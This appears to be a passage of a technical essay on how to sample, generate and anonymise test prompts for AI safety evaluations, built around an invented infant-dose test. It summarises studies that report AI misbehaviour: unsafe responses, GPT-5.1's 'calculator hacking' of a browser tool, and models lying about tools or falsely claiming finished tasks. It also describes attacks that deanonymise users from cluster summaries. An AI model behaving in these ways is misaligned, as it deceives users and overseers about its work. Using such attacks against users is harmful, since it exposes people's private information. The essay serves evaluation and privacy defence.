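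$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h \hat{p}_h = 0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 2.0\%$$

where $W_h$ is the share of use in stratum $h$ and $\hat{p}_h$ is the failure rate measured there. In this example the equal split doesn't even cost any overall precision. The margin on the 2.0% is about 0.9 points, against 1.0 for a purely random draw, because the conversations in other languages vary more and benefit more from the extra numbers.

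To compute the sampling weights, the company must know the stratum of every conversation, including those it doesn't draw. Language and length are easy to obtain. Identifying whether the parent gives the baby's weight requires another facet, and errors in that facet become errors in the sampling weights. For the infant test, it would also make sense to put the 2,160 conversations in the original cluster and the less tidy 1,440 outside it in separate strata.

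Four yes-or-no divisions produce 16 strata, with an average of 47 conversations each in a sample of 750. Even if the model makes no mistakes in a stratum of that size, its failure rate there could still be 6%. It is better to use only the two or three divisions most likely to affect the answer. If a stratum is too small in the frame, the company can run its classifier on more traffic, because the original million was only a sample.

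### Typical cases and hard cases

Choosing the conversations closest to the centre of the cluster because they seem most typical would probably make the test too easy. Clio measures distance between summaries, so the central conversations are the ones whose summaries most resemble the average, with a parent, a baby, a common medicine and a clear question. The summaries also don't show spelling mistakes or missing details. Many of the test items would be near copies of each other, which would reduce the effective sample size again.

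The other shortcut is to collect conversations that went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes "challenging prompts" built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues report that 16.9% of GPT-5.4's responses to challenging prompts about violence were unsafe, while real traffic had about 14 unsafe responses of that kind per 100,000. For sexual content, the figures were 6.7% and about 110 per 100,000.

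Some gap is inevitable because the real-traffic rate counts every response, including the vast majority on other subjects. But the ratio was about 1,200 for violence and 60 for sexual content, so no single correction factor would convert a score on the challenging prompts into a real-traffic rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts produced no unsafe responses, although real traffic had about 11 per 100,000. The uniform sample also better predicted which misbehaviours would become more common after release.

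Hard sets also have a less obvious flaw. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of giving a bad answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and the company keeps the roughly 100 prompts where the model happened to fail. If the company runs the same model on those prompts again, it will fail on only about ten. A new model that is no better would appear to have fixed 90% of the problems. The company has to rerun the old model too and compare the new one with that result.

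Hard cases are still useful, because a representative sample of 750 may contain only two or three babies who were born prematurely or have already had a dose of another medicine. Anthropic used both kinds of data in its guidance study. It first measured sycophancy on the random sample, then tested new models on conversations from user feedback in which older models had been sycophantic. The second test deliberately puts models under pressure and does not estimate how often users encounter sycophancy.

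The infant-dose test should likewise have a representative part and a hard part, with separate scores. If a model fails 2% of 750 representative prompts and 40% of 250 hard ones, the combined failure rate is 11.5%. That isn't the failure rate for any group of parents, and it would change if the company added another 50 hard prompts.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the company most fears a tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point, and that this happens in one answer in 10,000. On a service with ten million conversations a day, three or four parents would receive such an answer every day. By the rule of three, the company would need 30,000 clean answers to rule out that rate. In a much smaller test, it would almost certainly see no overdoses. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a result of zero can't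 distinguish a rate of one in $10^{10}$ from one in $10^{20}$.

One remedy is importance sampling, in which the tester samples from a source where the failure is more common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the distortion. Stratified sampling with weights is a simple case. If 5% of the conversations mention a premature baby and the company suspects more failures among them, it can include all of them and give their failure rate a 5% weight in the overall estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample this way in future versions of their method.

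Wu and Hilton tested automated versions, in which an algorithm searches for inputs likely to trigger a chosen output. They used very small models with up to four layers, and checked the estimates against more than four billion random samples per input distribution. The importance-sampling methods beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets such searches often find no trigger, which makes the estimate zero. The importance-sampling methods also require the exact probability of every input, which nobody can supply for parents' messages.

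In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and change the model. A model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that looks safe may not be. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around its training. When the model gave only its most likely response, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful response.

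Ten thousand attempts per prompt is expensive, so the team built less safe versions of each model. They recorded the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added it back while the model was writing. They could also blend the altered model with the original, or switch to the original after the first few words. An automatic search over a tenth of the requests chose the best combination. The estimate for a prompt is then

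$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $k$ responses from the unsafe version, the fraction compares how likely each version was to write it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version produces a certain bad answer in one response out of ten, and the real model in one out of 10,000, each occurrence counts as 0.001. Five hundred responses would contain about 50 such answers, and the estimate would come out near 0.0001. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on small sets of leading questions, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behaviours.

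The team then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The model Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A dose test with one neat wording per situation could therefore miss many failures, although harmful requests that a model has learned to refuse may be more sensitive to wording than ordinary medical questions.

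The method needs access to the model's weights, which a company has for its own models. Angell and colleagues tested only single-message prompts and models that don't reason before answering, and they relied on a judge model that makes mistakes. They also left out requests that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 brute-force attempts, so their comparison doesn't confirm the smallest estimates. For infant doses, pushing a model towards harmful compliance also may not make it misplace decimal points, and the estimate is efficient only if the unsafe version often makes the same mistake as the original model. The company would probably have to build the unsafe version from examples of wrong doses.

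The other approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. They rank the prompts and ask how high the probability is for the top one in 100, the top one in 1,000 and so on. Under fairly general conditions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, they expect the top values to follow

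$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-k}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts. Suppose that one infant-dose prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing an overdose, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The logarithm has halved, from −4 to −2 in base ten. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 10% chance and one in 100,000 about 32%. A test of 1,000 prompts might show no overdose, yet among 100,000 parents there would probably be somebody whose wording produced one about a third of the time.

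For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using four Claude models, they fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

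A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is far more informative than a test result of zero failures. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

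Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a forecast from typed questions does not cover photographed labels, and it becomes less reliable as parents' questions change. The curve also depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can move it considerably.

The two methods can work together, since measuring the elicitation probabilities takes less compute with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to forecast the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the requests at random, so the 70% were mostly other rewordings of questions already in the 30%. Forecasting the risk from questions that nobody has asked yet is likely to be harder.

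## Choosing where the test prompts come from

The company has selected several hundred conversations about infant doses, but it can't paste parents' private messages into a test that many people will handle. It can keep the parents' words and restrict who sees them, or have someone else write new messages. It has six main options, and the more realistic ones usually expose more private text.

| Route | How it produces a prompt | Realism | Who sees users' private text | Who can receive the prompts |
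|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Software removes identifying details from a real conversation and cuts it off after a user message | Highest | Automated systems, and anyone who checks the grading | The company's own testers |
| Shared conversations | Users send a conversation to the company, for example as feedback | Real wording, but an unusual selection | Staff covered by the users' consent | Depends on the consent |
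| Rewriting | A model or authorised reviewer rewords a real prompt and changes its details | Fairly high if the rewriter adds nothing | The rewriter, and whoever checks for leaks | Contractors, and perhaps outsiders after a privacy check |
| Generation from a summary | A model invents prompts that fit the cluster's description | Low to moderate | Nobody | Anyone, if the summary is safe to release |
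| Hired writers | People write prompts on the cluster's topic or act out a scenario | Moderate to high | Nobody | Anyone |
| Public datasets | Software searches published conversations for matches | Real wording, but from other users and often older | Nobody | Anyone, within the dataset's licence |

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues give the fullest account of replay. They pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix), and have the new model write the next response. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying details beforehand, and the team publishes only overall rates.

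Replaying real conversations keeps most of what makes parents' questions hard, including the misspellings, the unstated weight of the child, and the ten earlier messages about a rash. It also gives the model few clues that it is being tested.

The prefix contains the old model's answers, which the new model might never have written. To see how much this matters, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in service and from when GPT-5.4 itself was. If the older prefixes had been the only source of error, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product.

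Replay stops after one response, which is a bigger problem for the infant test than for OpenAI's estimates across all kinds of ChatGPT use. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve those estimates. But when a parent leaves out the baby's weight, a good model will often ask for it, and the dangerous mistake may come after the parent replies. The stored conversation has no reply to that question because the parent was talking to a different model.

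OpenAI used models to grade answers, but for infant doses the company will also want a paediatrician to check the grading by reviewing at least some of the answers. To do that, the paediatrician has to read what the parents wrote.

Reading conversations is easier to justify when users chose to share them, and Anthropic has used feedback conversations to stress-test new models for sycophancy. But shared conversations could miss the failures that matter most here. People are likely to send feedback when an answer annoys or delights them, while a parent who is confidently given the wrong dose usually doesn't know it is wrong.

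### Replaying conversations that involve tools

Some models search the web, run commands or edit files before they answer. A stored conversation contains only the results of the old model's requests, so if the new model searches for something else, there is no result to return. Letting an unreleased model use live systems is risky because it could leak or damage data, which is the behavior the test is meant to detect.

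Williams and colleagues had another model write the tool responses instead. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and for which they had the full state of the code. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical request could get an identical result, including failures such as a service being down
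- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, they gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the added context, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

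That is a large improvement, though it only shows that one judge couldn't tell the difference. The simulator and the judge both ran on GPT-5.4, and the team had spent eight rounds tuning the two prompts against each other. The original conversation also helps less when the new model responds very differently from the old one, which is often when a tester most wants to know what happens.

Simulated tools could make the results of the infant-dose test misleading. If the model looks up a dosing chart and the simulator invents a plausible one with a wrong number, a model that follows the chart correctly will give a wrong dose and fail. Searching the web changes very little in the outside world, so the company could let the model use the real search tool. Better still, it could save a fixed copy of the relevant pages so that every model gets the same chart.

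### One request through three routes

If the prompts have to leave the restricted environment, the company can reword real ones or have a model invent new ones from the cluster's summary. Both methods can change the question. In an invented example, a mother has been describing her son's fever and then types "theo had the pink one at like 10 can i give more now hes 7 months".

| Route | Resulting prompt (invented) | What it loses |
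|---|---|---|
| Replay | The whole conversation, ending "[name] had the pink one at like 10 can i give more now hes 7 months" | The mother's reply if the model asks which medicine it was |
| Rewriting | "My 8-month-old had a dose of infant ibuprofen about four hours ago. Can I give another one?" | The earlier messages, and the uncertainty about the medicine and the time |
| Generation from the summary | "What is the correct dose of infant paracetamol for a 7-month-old who weighs 8 kg?" | The earlier dose, and any sign that information is missing |

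The original question tests whether the model finds out what "the pink one" is and how long ago ten o'clock was. The rewritten prompt tests only whether it knows how far apart the doses should be, and the generated prompt is close to an arithmetic exercise, so a model could pass both and still give the mother dangerous advice.

The rewriter should not have guessed the medicine and worked out the time to make the question read more clearly. The company could reduce such errors by having the rewriter first list the details the user left out, then forbidding it to add them. Changing the baby's age to protect the family's privacy also needs care. Changing it from seven months to eight is probably harmless, but changing it from three months to one month is not, because a fever in a very young baby calls for a doctor.

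Anthropic used usage clusters as the source for most of the tasks in a welfare test of Claude Mythos Preview's preferences, described in the model's system card. Anthropic gave models pairs of tasks and asked them to complete the one they preferred, to learn whether they have stable preferences. A model wrote the tasks, and Anthropic filtered them for realism. The clusters covered coding, writing, analysis and other everyday requests. A further 430 tasks covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose what to explore.

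Another welfare test in the same card also started from clusters. Anthropic used Clio to find the kinds of conversation in which existing Claude models expressed positive or negative emotion. In 97% of the negative ones, the model had failed at a task and the user had criticised it. For each cluster, Claude Opus 4.6 then played that kind of user in 30 conversations.

Prompts that are a little too complete probably do little harm in a ranking of preferred tasks. In one of the highest-rated tasks, a worried pet owner gives the dog's age, says which blood values are abnormal and explains that they want to be prepared before calling the vet back. A test of dose questions would leave out many of the dangerous cases if the parents in its prompts were all this thorough.

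### How synthetic prompts differ from real ones

Recent experiments suggest these problems are common. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries to a Danish search system with three synthetic sets of the same size. The real queries averaged 7.0 words, and only 21% were well-formed sentences. Two of the synthetic sets averaged 14.4 and 21.5 words. The third, made of keywords, averaged 6.5, but only 0.2% of its queries were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real queries. A company that checks only average length would miss this difference.

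In most of the datasets in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), synthetic questions were also more specific and technical than human questions, which were often general or vague. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) studied an assistant for students' administrative questions. A model wrote the synthetic questions from the assistant's documents, so every one had an answer there, but nearly half of the questions that people supplied in a survey needed live information or a refusal.

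However, real questions aren't always harder. The survey questions were concentrated on a few popular pages, so a system that always returned the same five pages scored 0.545 on them and 0.233 on the synthetic set. An unrealistic mix of questions can raise or lower a score.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to generating prompts from a cluster. They took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had a model briefly describe the user's task in each one. Other models then played a user with that task. Some were given a generic persona ("a human user"), and others a persona that suited the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The last column below measures how much the personal details revealed by the simulated users differed from those in the real conversations,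 with zero meaning no difference.

| Who played the user | Words per conversation | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – |
| UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages | 90 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, suited persona | 524 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, suited persona | 2,102 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 57.9 |
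| Gemma 3, suited persona | 412 | 89.0 |

The suited personas made all three models wordier and less realistic about personal details. Presumably the models treated every detail they were given about the character as something to mention. A company that tells a model to play "the anxious father of a seven-month-old who weighs 8 kg" should expect the first message to include the baby's weight.

Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback than real ones, and Liu and colleagues warn that testing with them may make chatbots look better than they are. Simulated users matched real users' apparent knowledge less closely on general health than on topics such as job applications. UserLM did best overall, but it had an advantage because its training data and some of the test conversations both came from WildChat.

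Asking a model to filter out unrealistic prompts may not help much. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users a higher quality score (0.851) than a human reference set (0.772). The researchers attribute the gap partly to longer conversations and partly to the simulators' fluent, cooperative style. A filter that favored the same style would remove casual prompts like "the pink one at like 10" and keep prompts that read like exam questions.

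Examples written by people help models generate more realistic queries. *CASTLE* (2026) compares ways of generating search queries by measuring how far their lengths and contents diverge from those of real queries, using KL divergence, where zero is an exact match. One method scored 12.91 without examples to imitate, 1.01 with examples from a survey, and 0.75 with real users' queries. The survey queries themselves scored 0.15, closer to real queries than anything a model wrote. These were short search queries, and the measure doesn't capture tone or missing context. Still, the small gap between the scores with survey examples and with real users' queries suggests that a company could get most of the benefit from examples people wrote for the purpose, without using anyone's private messages.

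### Simulating what the parent says next

A simulated user could supply the reply that replay lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested how realistic such replies are. It took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's real next message with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

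The simulator reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judge model labeled false, real users objected 12.2% of the time, while the simulator objected 58.1% of the time. The simulator was often correcting a belief it was supposed to hold.

Using a simulated parent could hide the failure that the infant test is meant to find. Suppose a parent suggests a dose that is too large and the model agrees. A real parent will probably thank the model and go to give the dose, but a simulated parent may point out the mistake, and then the model will apologise and correct itself, and the conversation will end safely.

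Two Claude simulators came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, although they pushed back far more often overall. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used models for labelling and the split by correctness was not originally planned. Huang recommends checking each simulator separately. For the infant test, it might be safer to write a few fixed replies ("about 8 kilos", "not sure, the bottle's in the other room") and use them to answer the model's questions.

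*SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, using simulated patients designed with more care for realism than most. The personas drew on real conversations, and local teams checked them. Real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the researchers consider live monitoring necessary after release.

### Hiring people

In 2024, Anthropic's hired writers wrote test prompts from cluster topics rather than from users' messages. Tamkin and colleagues chose the topics by looking for clusters with high rates of refusals or safety flags, then picking those where the model was clearly refusing harmless requests.

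The company's instructions to the writers probably matter a great deal. Someone told to "write a question about infant medicine doses" will tend to write a complete question, much as a model does. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a better method in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, although they were testing chatbots rather than collecting prompts. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what care they needed and why. Most had a chatbot to help, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details so that people had to choose what to mention.

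In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

The team also had models play the patients in the same scenarios. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while people using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. For identifying conditions, the simulated scores were unrelated to the human scores, so the simulations didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but people's first messages would probably be much the same, since they write them before the chatbot has said anything.

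The company could do something similar for infant doses by giving people a picture of a medicine bottle, a note saying when the baby last had some and a few irrelevant facts about the evening, then asking them to get help from a chatbot. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person for up to two scenarios. At that rate, participant payments for 600 conversations would come to £675, which is very little for a safety test. The participants wouldn't be looking after a screaming baby, though, and the researchers acknowledge that their study did not capture the stress of a real emergency.

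### Searching public datasets

Public datasets contain real users' wording that anyone may read. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for people seeking health information. They first removed conversations that were toxic or not in English. A model then discarded those that weren't about health, along with fiction and academic work, which left about 37,000. A second pass with examples of unwanted conversations reduced these to 16,000. Removing duplicates and other off-topic conversations left about 11,000, with 25,000 user messages. On a test set of 300, an expert agreed with 85% of the model's decisions to include a conversation.

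The messages averaged 24 tokens, or fewer than 20 English words. Many users revealed important details late, for example that a doctor had already ruled out the treatment they were asking about. About 23% of messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work for a particular condition. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these and agreed that 18 asked about an inappropriate treatment. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a medical procedure on their child at home. The model correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then explained how to do the procedure.

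These patterns would be useful in the infant test, which should include parents who have already settled on a dose and only want confirmation. But the search kept only about one in 180 of roughly two million conversations, and those cover every branch of medicine, so probably few are about doses for babies. Paruchuri and colleagues also point out that people probably hold back when they know their chats will become public, and a parent who has just given the wrong dose has good reason to.

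### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Public datasets may be the only source of real conversations for outside evaluators. *WildChat* (2024) gathered a million conversations by offering users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for explicit consent to collect their transcripts. OpenAI was able to check how well these conversations substitute for its private traffic because it has access to both.

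Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. They measured how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, then compared these rates with those in ChatGPT traffic after each model's release. The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. So if the WildChat estimate for one kind of misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical error would put the true figure at about 4 or 24.

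Some errors were much larger. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a fuller version of the experiment with five models and 19 categories of misbehaviour. They found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. For the same estimate of ten per 100,000, that range runs from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This accuracy is enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a model meets a strict limit.

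WildChat is also only a moderate guide to which of two models is better. For the three GPT-5 models in the paper, comparisons based on it were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did reveal a fault specific to GPT-5.1, a misuse of the browser tool called "calculator hacking", which appeared at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use.

The estimates were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agent-like work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure may exaggerate the typical gap, because a ratio becomes very large when one of the rates is close to zero. The average error across all the misalignment categories, most of which belong to this group, was only a factor of 3.6. Still, larger errors for agent-like work are unsurprising, because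 about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside evaluators are also at a disadvantage because companies rarely release their models' full reasoning. When OpenAI hid the reasoning from its grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error changed little for most categories but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as one might expect when the evidence is a doubt that the model never mentioned to the user.

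An outsider can run the same public prompts on every company's models, which no company can do with its private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tried this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models with artificial conversations about high-stakes misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary chats may reveal something about serious risks, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, and the researchers don't know which. They also admit that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

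Nobody has shown that the estimated rates hold for other companies' models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's products unusually well. Another company would have to compare WildChat with its own traffic to find out how well it fits. The dataset's age is easier to fix, because OpenAI used conversations from 2023 and 2024, and a larger release, which Huang used, runs to July 2025.

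To build a test about infant doses, an outsider could search the whole dataset for relevant questions and use them as examples of how parents write. Hired participants or a model could then write the several hundred prompts the test needs.

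## Keeping users' private information out of the test set

A test prompt can expose a user far more easily than a cluster summary. The two-sentence summary of the infant-dose cluster describes what 2,400 conversations have in common, but a prompt may contain one parent's own words, with the baby's age, the time of the last dose and whatever else the parent mentioned.

The prompt is also kept longer and shared more widely. To compare next year's model with this year's, the company has to keep the same prompts, while search tools improve and more information about the family appears online. Engineers and contractors get copies, and perhaps outside evaluators do too. Running the test on another company's model sends every prompt to that company. Once the company publishes the test, it can't take the prompts back.

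### How a prompt can identify someone

| Kind of exposure | Test item (invented) | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifier | "can you email the dose chart to marta.oduya@example.com, theo is 7 months and 8 kilos" | Who asked |
| Telling combination | "I'm the only vet on the island and one of our triplets has a fever. They came at 29 weeks. How much paracetamol?" | Who asked, and that the babies were premature |
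| Small group | "All six babies in our church's Tuesday group have whooping cough. How much ibuprofen can mine have?" | What is wrong with six babies, without knowing who asked |

Software can find the email address because email addresses have a fixed form. The second item contains no names, and each detail fits many people, but together the details probably fit only one family. From the third, a neighbour who knows the church would learn about all six babies, even without working out which parent wrote the message.

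Anthropic's threat model for the Clio results it shares with outside researchers includes four harms: linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, revealing an organisation's private plans, and disclosing information about a small group. An attack can therefore succeed without identifying one person. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming is much less serious than narrowing one to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship.

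The company can often remove an identifying detail without damaging the test. The dose for the triplet may depend on the premature birth, but not on the island or the mother's job. Removal is harder when the medical detail itself could identify the user, such as a rare disease that makes a common fever medicine unsafe. Removing the disease would remove the reason for including the item, so a clinician should write a question about the disease from scratch.

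### Attacks on cluster summaries

Researchers have mostly tested the privacy of summaries, because those are what companies publish. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other strings in about 60% of them. A program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

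Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and removed anything that matched the pattern of an identifier. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test was easier to pass because the redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings. It also counted only exact copies, so a description that identified someone in different words would have passed.

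Clio's instructions forbid names and other private details, so the 50 out of 52 figure is weak evidence about Clio. It is more relevant to test prompts, because a replayed conversation is entirely quotation.

*CLIOPATRA* describes a more demanding attack, run on a local copy of Clio. The researchers mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat and tried to learn what disease each invented user had. They assumed the attacker was an outsider who knew how the system worked and could add their own chats and read the resulting summaries. The attacker also knew the target's age, gender and one symptom.

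According to the abstract, the attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases. In the detailed results, the strongest version's success rate ranged from 39% when Clio ran on Claude models to 81% when it ran on Qwen, a family of open models. Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. In a related experiment, Clio's automated privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a disease and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating.

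The attack worked less well on larger samples. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it recovered the disease for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. But every disease it named in that test was correct.

To test whether cluster descriptions could reveal someone's identity, Anthropic gave the descriptions from three outside studies to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and a two-week deadline. The lab identified nobody, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's own wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

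Anthropic examined what a reader could learn from the published clusters. It considered attackers who plant conversations but judged the threat impractical, because they would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and their chats would have to be randomly sampled from enormous traffic and then pass automated and human review. *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details, that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of conversations, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

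The audit is good evidence that those clusters were safe to publish, but weaker evidence about the next release, especially as more outsiders help design studies. Neither the audit nor the attacks tested prompts. Anthropic's threat model also excludes internal use of Clio, which is how staff would build a test set.

### What automatic redaction misses

A company that replays real conversations has to remove names first, but language models often miss names that look like other words. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place, a company or a mineral. They put the names into short passages and asked 12 models to find them. The models typically missed 20 to 40% of these names, although they found nearly all of the most common American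 names. GPT-5 recognised 97% of the common names but only 12% of those that resembled minerals, such as the surname Adomite.

Ordinary requests can make the problem worse. When Pham and colleagues gave Clio's summariser conversations in which a user wanted a passage paraphrased, it leaked 3.9% of the unusual names. The figure rose to 18.2% when the user also asked the assistant to keep the name exactly as written, apparently because the summariser followed that instruction too. A parent who wants a note for the nursery might easily make the same request about a baby's name.

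*RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of text anonymisers, found that none of the tools it tested performed well when a text only implied the identifying details. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio left almost twice the risk of re-identification in other languages as in English. Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk most, but it often deleted harmless words too, which in a dose test could include the hour of the last dose.

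In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the model card for Privacy Filter, a redaction model that looks for eight kinds of text: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of these covers a description such as "the only vet on the island", which could identify someone. The model might also remove a baby's date of birth, so the company would have to replace it with "seven months old" to preserve the age.

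### Identifying people from what remains

In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Li linked six of the 24 to specific publications using ordinary language models with web search. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

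In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) believe they identified nine of 33 scientists from the same transcripts. They could measure accuracy properly in another experiment because its 338 participants, all users of the forum Hacker News, had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and usernames, an AI agent still identified 67% of the users, for $1 to $4 each. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link an account to their real name are easier to find than most.

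The most useful experiment for a company choosing how to protect text is in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview described. They then tested several ways of protecting the text on 143 interviews in which at least one of their 12 model set-ups had identified the person.

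| Protection | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar terms | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a specially trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking alone, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked about as well as removing the risky passages and changed less text, but they kept every set-up from identifying the person in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Instructing the models not to identify anyone lowered the average identification rate to 21.6%, but that doesn't protect a released test, because an attacker can write their own instructions.

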